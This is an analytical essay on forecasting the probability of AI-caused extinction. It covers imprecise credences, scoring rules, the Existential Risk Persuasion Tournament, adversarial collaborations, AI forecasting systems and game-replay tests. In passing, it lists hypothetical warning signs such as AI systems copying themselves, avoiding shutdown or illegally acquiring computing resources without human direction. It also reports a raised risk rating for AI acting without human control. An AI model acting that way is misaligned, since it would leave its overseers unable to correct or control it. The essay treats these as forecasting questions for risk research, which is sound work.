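A range of credences looks like a confidence interval but has a different meaning. If 52% of 1,000 randomly chosen voters support a candidate, a pollster can give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55% for the candidate's support among all voters. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure in about 95% of repeated polls. Nobody can repeatedly sample extinctions caused by AI, and a range of 0.1% to 10% for the probability of such an extinction is not an estimate of some true credence.

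The spread of opinion in a group is different from a range given by one person. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the probability of extinction, but each may have had one definite number in mind.

Forecasters can also give a single number and rate separately how well founded it is. American intelligence agencies do this by adding a "confidence level" to their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that such a level mixes up three things:

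- how far the estimate rests on evidence about the case, and not on what the analyst assumed beforehand;
- how widely reasonable people could differ about the estimate;
- how much the analyst expects further investigation to change it.

These can vary independently of the probability and of one another. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, told President Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But he could give this judgment only low confidence, because his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. Analysts also thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so he had time to wait for more evidence.

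They were less sure that Osama bin Laden was in the house in Abbottabad, and they disagreed more. Barack Obama ordered that raid in 2011, after new ways of gathering information had failed for months to identify the people inside. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed since the previous autumn.

To test whether officials use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. They independently varied the chance that the hostages were in the building (60% or 75%) and each of the three aspects of confidence. All three aspects affected how the professionals judged the proposed operations. This suggests that a single label such as "low confidence" discards information that officials would use, although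 hypothetical scenarios can't show how much weight a president would give each aspect.

An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI scores badly on the first two aspects, because it rests heavily on prior assumptions and reasonable people differ about it enormously. It may do better on the last, because another year of study would probably change few minds.

Friedman and Zeckhauser measure the range of reasonable opinion by asking how credible an analyst finds each possible estimate. An analyst who can answer doesn't need an imprecise credence. For example, if they think 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate, they can average them and say 5.05%. Levi, Walley and Joyce have in mind a forecaster whose evidence doesn't support such weights.

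### A choice that the range leaves open

Suppose a government could spend $100 billion on a safety programme that would cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. It values the harm from the catastrophe at $100 trillion. If p is the probability without the programme, the expected harm avoided is

0.1 × p × $100 trillion

An adviser reports that p is between 0.1% and 10%.

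| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | −$90 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | +$900 billion |

The range would have been enough to decide on a much cheaper or much more expensive programme. A programme with the same effect would be worth buying at every probability in the range if it cost $5 billion, and at none of them if it cost $2 trillion. At $100 billion, the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 1%, which the adviser doesn't know.

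The government needs a further rule to decide. Levi would permit any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, which here permits both buying and refusing. A government that guards against the worst case should buy, because it will plan for 10%. The middle of the range doesn't settle the matter, because the ordinary average of the two ends is 5.05%, which favours buying, but their geometric average is 1%, where the programme just breaks even.

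The main argument for a single number is that the government will act as if it had one. If it does nothing, it is treating the probability as below 1%, whatever its adviser wrote. Officials who would prefer to do nothing can use a wide range as an excuse, and the public may never learn that they have in effect taken the optimistic side. This argument is strong, but a single refusal to act shows only that the government treated the probability as below 1%, not whether it would put it at 0.9% or 0.01%. An honest range also shows ministers that the evidence doesn't settle the choice, so they must defend it on other grounds, such as who should bear the burden of proof.

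People who give ranges can also turn down a series of bets that together guarantee a profit. Suppose someone gives an AI-caused national power cut by 2030 a range of 0.1% to 10%. A trader offers to sell them a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the power cut happens. The expected result lies between a loss of $4.90 and a gain of $5, so they may refuse. The trader then offers to buy an identical ticket from them for $6. The expected result lies between a loss of $4 and a gain of $5.90, so they may refuse again. Accepting both offers would have earned them $1 whether or not the power cut happened. Anyone with a single credence would have accepted at least one offer, because every probability is either above 5%, which favours buying, or below 6%, which favours selling.

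The philosopher Adam Elga raised this problem in 2010. A defender of ranges can reply that someone who knows both offers are coming should accept both, since a guaranteed dollar is better than nothing under every probability in the range. That works if people plan ahead, but governments often make related decisions years apart, under different ministers. Even with a plan, later choices can depart from it. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) examines people who guard against the worst case. If they update every probability in their range on new evidence and then choose, their choices don't always match the plan that was best beforehand.

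A range can also hide a disagreement worth discussing. When Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was in the house, the leader of the CIA team hunting him said 95% and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he remembered how the agency had misjudged Iraq's weapons on circumstantial evidence. If both had answered "60% to 95%", Obama would have had less reason to ask.

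For most purposes, a forecaster should give one number and say how far other reasonable estimates might lie from it and what evidence would change it. A forecaster who can't choose a number should give a range and check whether it includes any threshold that matters to the reader.

### Scoring a range

Proper scores give forecasters with a single credence a reason to report it. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts given as a lower and an upper probability.

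No strictly proper score can give a forecaster whose credence is a range a clear reason to report that range. Suppose Ana's credence in an event is the range from 0.1% to 10%, and Ben's is exactly 3%. Ana has a clear reason to report her range only if its expected score is at least as good as that of any other report, whichever probability in the range she uses to calculate it. If she uses 3%, reporting the range must therefore do at least as well as reporting "3%". But Ben also uses 3%, and a strictly proper score must give him a better expected score for "3%" than for the range.

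Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that relaxing the requirement so that honest and dishonest reports may tie doesn't help much. A scoring rule that never gives anyone a reason to misreport must still give every forecast the same score.

The result is a particular problem for Joyce, who argued both that credences are rational or irrational because of how close they are to the truth, and that they should often be imprecise. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views. A defender of ranges could give up the first view and still argue that thin evidence justifies a range, but could no longer use accuracy to argue that credences should be coherent.

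Calibration is no better at detecting vague forecasts. Höltgen extends it to ranges by checking whether the number of events that occur is between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Someone who gives 0.1% to 10% to each of 100 events passes if between one and ten of them happen. Someone who says "0% to 100%" every time always passes. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* also finds the obvious extension very weak and proposes a stricter one, called sharp calibration.

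Many surveys avoid the problem by requiring one number from everybody, including people who don't have one. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, work out what such people will report under an ordinary proper score. If they follow Levi's rule, they may give any number in their set, because each is the best report if it is taken as the probability. If they guard against the worst case under the Brier score, they will give the number in their range closest to 50%.

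For Ana, that number is 10%. If she reports x and the event's probability is p, her expected penalty is

p(1 − 2x) + x²

For any x below 50%, the expected penalty is highest when p is 10%. Her worst expected penalty is therefore 0.0998 if she reports 0.1%, 0.0949 if she reports 3%, and 0.09 if she reports 10%. Reporting more than 10% raises it again. A reader who saw her answer would think she was more worried than Ben, when she was only protecting her score. Nobody knows how many respondents to AI surveys think like this, but single numbers from cautious people with wide ranges would be biased upwards for rare events.

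Singh and colleagues propose a way to get forecasters to report ranges honestly by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a decision-maker always averages the two ends of a range and pays the forecaster a share of whatever the resulting decision earns. Ana's range averages to 5.05%, but so does a range of 5% to 5.1%, so she has no reason to be honest about the width. If the decision-maker instead chooses the weights on the two ends at random after she has reported, the decision will sometimes depend mostly on her lower figure and sometimes mostly on her upper one, so she does best by reporting both honestly.

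The theorem doesn't apply to this method because Ana no longer has to compare reports by every probability in her set. Instead, she calculates her expected earnings using the decision-maker's weights, whatever they turn out to be. That is a lot to ask of someone who thought her evidence supported no weights. In practice she answers two precise questions, one about her most optimistic forecast and one about her most pessimistic. The decision-maker must also know the outcome before paying her, so the method can't reward a forecast of extinction. Researchers are still working out the theory. *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities* (Bailie and Derr, 2025) investigates which features of a set of probabilities can be elicited by minimising a risk.

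### When rival theories predict the same history

A range is most useful if evidence will eventually narrow it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that evidence won't narrow the range for AI catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth is canonical even though the asteroid has never hit before, because each new observation of its orbit moves everyone's estimate towards the same figure.

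AI catastrophe is different, according to the essay, because optimistic and pessimistic theories both fit the history of AI so far. The argument uses Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the pessimistic theory divided by its probability under the optimistic one. If the past year's events were equally probable under both theories, the ratio is 1 and those events give no reason to favor either theory more than before.

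One person might give the pessimistic theory a 20% probability and another 0.12%. For simplicity, we assume that catastrophe is certain if the theory is true and impossible if it is false.

| | Before | After a ratio of 1.05 | After a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 20% | 20.8% | 96.2% |
| Optimist | 0.12% | 0.126% | 10.7% |

If every year brought evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, the optimist would need about 110 years to reach the pessimist's current 20%. A range would also barely change, since one year of such evidence would turn 0.1%–10% into 0.105%–10.4%.

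The essay traces a person's starting odds to the framework they think in. It contrasts Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition with Yudkowsky's reply, a parable about an approaching asteroid. Each framework makes some futures easy to describe and others complicated. If people with different frameworks give simpler theories more weight, as one formal theory of learning recommends, they will start from different odds. In that theory, every extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its weight. The odds implied by probabilities of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of 208, so a difference of eight digits, a factor of 256, would more than account for the dispute.

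People may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and another that the shock will prompt governments to regulate it in time.

The essay also objects to defining the catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, because nobody could ever confirm that a loss was permanent. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the tournament's question, which has a definite threshold and deadline.

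The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a thousand years of safe AI would not overcome people's starting odds. That could be true only of a pessimistic theory that never expects the catastrophe at any particular time. If the theory implies a 1% risk each year, it gives a safe millennium a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

and the pessimist would have to abandon it. Over ten safe years the figure is 0.90, so the essay is on firmer ground about the period that matters to governments today. Whether other evidence from that period could do more depends on whether optimists and pessimists expect different things to happen before any catastrophe.

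### Looking for evidence that discriminates

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable warning sign and what it would mean. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of computing resources illegally and without human direction. If pessimists think this must precede a catastrophe and expect it soon, each year it doesn't happen should reassure them.

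The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for such signs in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, forecast and argued for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

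The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes should close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

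That small figure supports the essay's main claim, with some qualifications. The METR question moved both groups in the same direction, so they could agree on what at least one piece of evidence meant. Sceptics would worry more if testers found such abilities, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without them.

Percentage points also understate how much a change could matter for a sceptic. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.3% would narrow the gap by little more than a point, but would now think the risk about eleven times as high and would support the $100 billion programme in the earlier example.

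We shouldn't expect much more from any one question, because coherent forecasters expect their own forecasts to stay the same on average. If both groups gave a crux the same chance of a yes, they would therefore expect the gap between them to stay the same on average after it resolved. They can expect the crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. The groups agreed on some important matters, such as the chance of powerful AI by 2100 (88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics).

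The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The two sets of forecasts imply different histories. If humans are still clearly in charge in 2060, that will be considerable evidence against the concerned group's view, though it will come too late for decisions governments face now.

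The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have converged more. The groups also found different questions informative. The concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems seeking power.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better questions by interviewing people individually. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then asked which events would change that probability and by how much. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how the probability would change if an event happened. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own probability of extinction.

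The team then measured how much each answer could be expected to reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, as a percentage of the reduction from learning the truth.

| Question | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI deprives many people of money, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Best question from existing forecasting sites | 0.28% |
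| Human-machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This suggests that many people are forecasting the wrong things if they want to learn about extinction.

The percentages are low partly because the events are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance, and would raise this to 5.5% after a warning sign that has a 10% chance of appearing, or lower it to 0.5% if the sign doesn't appear. The sign would multiply the estimate more than fivefold. Yet if we measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), learning whether the sign appears would remove only 2.3% of it on average, because the sign probably won't appear, and even a 5.5% forecast would not settle whether extinction will happen.

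Eight forecasters are too few to establish which question is best, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly. They were also predicting how they would respond to events that had not happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected.

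## Does accuracy on settled AI questions carry over to AI risk?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction caused by AI, but readers could give more weight to people who have done well on AI questions with known answers. This idea can be tested directly with the XPT, because the same people forecast both the next few years of AI and human extinction.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, who worked on 172 questions from June to October 2022 and finished about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and could win prizes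 for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate: the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

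However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

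The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

A real connection could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. If R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill, then

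observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If R is 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. A true correlation of 0.8 would show up as 0.4, which the institute would almost certainly have noticed. The scores also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they might miss a skill specific to AI.

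### Four AI surprises with one cause

The two groups differed most clearly on AI progress. The table adds three tests to the olympiad result. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
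|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. Each ratio is the betting score of a sceptic who shared the experts' credences and bet against the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

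2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = 65

Odds of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But on the same assumption, the superforecasters would have given all four results together a probability of about one in 32,000, and hardly any of them can have believed that. Anyone who thought AI might improve quickly would have expected it to do well on several tests at once.

At the other extreme, suppose that fast progress was sure to bring all four results and slow progress would bring none. We would then learn only that progress was fast. The superforecasters' average probability across the four was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%, which favours the experts by 2.5 to 1. Using any single test instead of the average gives a ratio between 2 and 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably much closer to this range than to 65 to 1, because similar language models, improved by similar methods,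 produced all four results.

The AI experts' advantage may also come partly from optimism about their own field. Both AI and climate experts expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were more accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among climate experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from climate experts.

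### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Three quarters of the group gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
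|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

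Most forecasts of test scores were close, and one was too high. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. Revenue was nearly double its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. People who expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later so, as in the XPT, short-term accuracy did not favour either view of the longer term.

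LEAP's panellists were further off. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.)

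The same thing nearly happened in the spring of 2026. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

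Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

### The Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

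In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. The company showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

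A simple base rate could have produced the 5%. One solution in about 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, thought even that too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years, with six problems left, gives

6 / 700 = 0.9% a year

Both figures come from a history in which only people worked on the problems. Mayland gave more weight to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of them. Later press reports suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland put the chance of success by 2030 at 40%, about twice the median forecast of either the panel's experts or its superforecasters.

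There was other evidence that a solution was near. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that "everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Expecting Navier–Stokes to be solved next doesn't mean expecting a solution within months, but that expectation made a rate based on all the problems a poor guide.

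LEAP's own question is still open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published, and until mathematicians generally accept it. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize. The institute took seven years to recognise the solution to the one problem solved earlier. A similar delay would run past 2030, and a panellist who gave the 2030 deadline a low probability could then get a good score even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave the 2027 deadline only 2%.

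### Bad luck or a bad method?

Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten interviewed see nothing wrong with how forecasters approach AI. Things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, and AI's abilities tend to improve together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 might amount to one large surprise. On this view, future errors should go in both directions. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly fails for AI. People who reason from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training models with more computing power, usually forecast badly, but they may do better on AI.

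If there had been only one surprise, forecasters should have learned from it. The forecasters of summer 2026 knew about the XPT's misses and the olympiad medals, so their errors should not have been correlated with the earlier ones. Suppose we count the four results in the XPT as a single surprise, with the superforecasters' average probability of 9.7%, and the Millennium problem as another. If the forecasters' methods were sound, the chance of both would be

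0.097 × 0.05 = 0.5%

That overstates the case, because people picked the Millennium question after the forecast had failed. A fair test needs a list of questions chosen beforehand. LEAP is building such a list, but few of its questions have resolved. Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a weakness of the whole field.

Counting bursts of progress rather than individual results would also help. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A forecaster who had doubted all of these results would have made something closer to one mistake than to dozens.

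Bad luck alone still seems an unlikely explanation for repeated misses after feedback. But base rates themselves don't seem to be the problem, because many of the people in Epoch AI's review also extrapolated from past figures and came close on most of the test scores. They used the recent record of AI systems, while the rate of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years comes from the record of human mathematicians. If the main mistake is choosing the wrong reference class, forecasters can correct it for test scores by using the AI trend, but there is no AI trend for extinction.

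### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, and they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy between superforecasters and the best system, built by Cassi AI, gave a p-value of 0.41. That system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

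The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' forecasts, also objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on looking up data. It also says the systems may copy the market prices they see. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that owes its score to market prices would have little to copy on a question such as extinction, for which no market gives a reliable price.

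Direct contests between people and AI systems also show close results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such cups as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

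These AI systems have still underestimated AI progress, like the human forecasters, including on the Millennium problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates for AI without working out what rapid progress would imply. Asking what would follow if superintelligence arrived by 2030 may not help either, because in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

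Anyone can now get a probability from an AI forecasting system for almost any question. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a broadcast in which Metaculus's product director used the site's tool, Autocast, to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's answer has no record of similar forecasts to support it.

### Replaying history in a game

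The institute's planned tests use Freeciv, a game in which players build rival civilisations. They avoid the shortage of outcomes because researchers can replay a saved position as many times as they like. If a forecaster gives a war a 30% chance and it breaks out in 300 of 1,000 replays, the forecaster was right about the frequency. Researchers can check this without grouping the war with any other event.

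Replays also make it possible to test forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a civilisation a 3% chance of destruction from a saved position and another gives it 0.38%, matching the XPT's median forecasts for extinction. In 1,000 replays, the first expects about 30 destructions and the second about four. The actual count would usually show which forecast was closer, whereas humanity's survival to 2100 would barely favour one over the other.

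Researchers can also measure the effect of one decision, such as whether a player signs a treaty, by changing it and playing another 1,000 games. They can then compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the corresponding frequencies in the games.

Astral Codex Ten suggests only that the gap between a system's accuracy on ordinary questions and on causal ones might be similar in the game Freeciv and in the real world. If a system predicted Freeciv wars well but misjudged the effects of treaties, governments would have a good reason to distrust its advice about AI laws. Success in the game would not show that the system can forecast the real world, where nobody knows all the rules and people invent things that have never existed.

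In another kind of replay, developers give an AI system only the information available at some past date and ask it to forecast what came next. Astral Codex Ten suggests doing this with a system that knows nothing of modern events, so that researchers could score long-range forecasts without waiting decades. This approach would provide many more outcomes, but they would all come from a past in which humanity survived.

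### From test scores to extinction

The best argument for carrying a record over to AI risk is that some forecasting skill is general. The XPT's participants beat the public by a wide margin on a mixture of subjects. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is reasonable to prefer such forecasters' views to those of somebody who has never checked a forecast. But both sides of the dispute over extinction include skilled forecasters, and 300 days is much shorter than the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

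A record on AI progress is also relevant to part of the extinction question, the probability that AGI arrives. Suppose one person shared the superforecasters' medians of 13% for AGI by 2070 and 1% for extinction by 2100 if it arrived. If the misses on AI progress made this person certain of AGI by 2070, their probability of extinction through AGI would rise from 0.13% to 1%. That is well above the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but only a third of the experts' 3%.

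The rest of the difference depends on the 1%, a judgment about how dangerous AGI would be. Faster progress might be a reason to raise it as well, since people would have less time to make AGI safe and would live with it for longer before 2100, but nobody can infer by how much from scores on mathematics tests. The two sides in the institute's adversarial collaboration already agreed that powerful AI by 2100 was likely, so proof that it was coming would have done little to settle their dispute about catastrophe.

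The survey that Epoch AI reviewed included a few questions about danger, which are more relevant to AI risk than questions about test scores. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025.

| Risk rating | Median probability of an increase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, from low to medium | 60% | Increased |
| Acting without human control, from low to medium | 65% | Increased |
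| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Increased |

The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts much help with such weapons. This suggests that even people worried about AI underestimate its dangerous abilities as well as its useful ones, but the evidence is weak because all three results depended on one company's judgment of its own models. A fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

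Several other things must also happen before a dangerous ability leads to a catastrophe. Someone who predicted all three increases could still believe that governments and companies will prevent the worst uses. To test that belief, forecasters need questions about how people respond to AI, such as whether a company withdraws a model after a serious incident. On the survey's one question about the public's response, people became less concerned than the forecasters expected, which suggests that errors about responses can go in the opposite direction.

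The next large group of XPT questions, including labor force participation in rich countries and casualties from nuclear weapons, resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from people who did not. If they do, readers will have a better reason to prefer one group's extinction forecast, though they will still have to assume that skill over eight years extends to the rest of the century.
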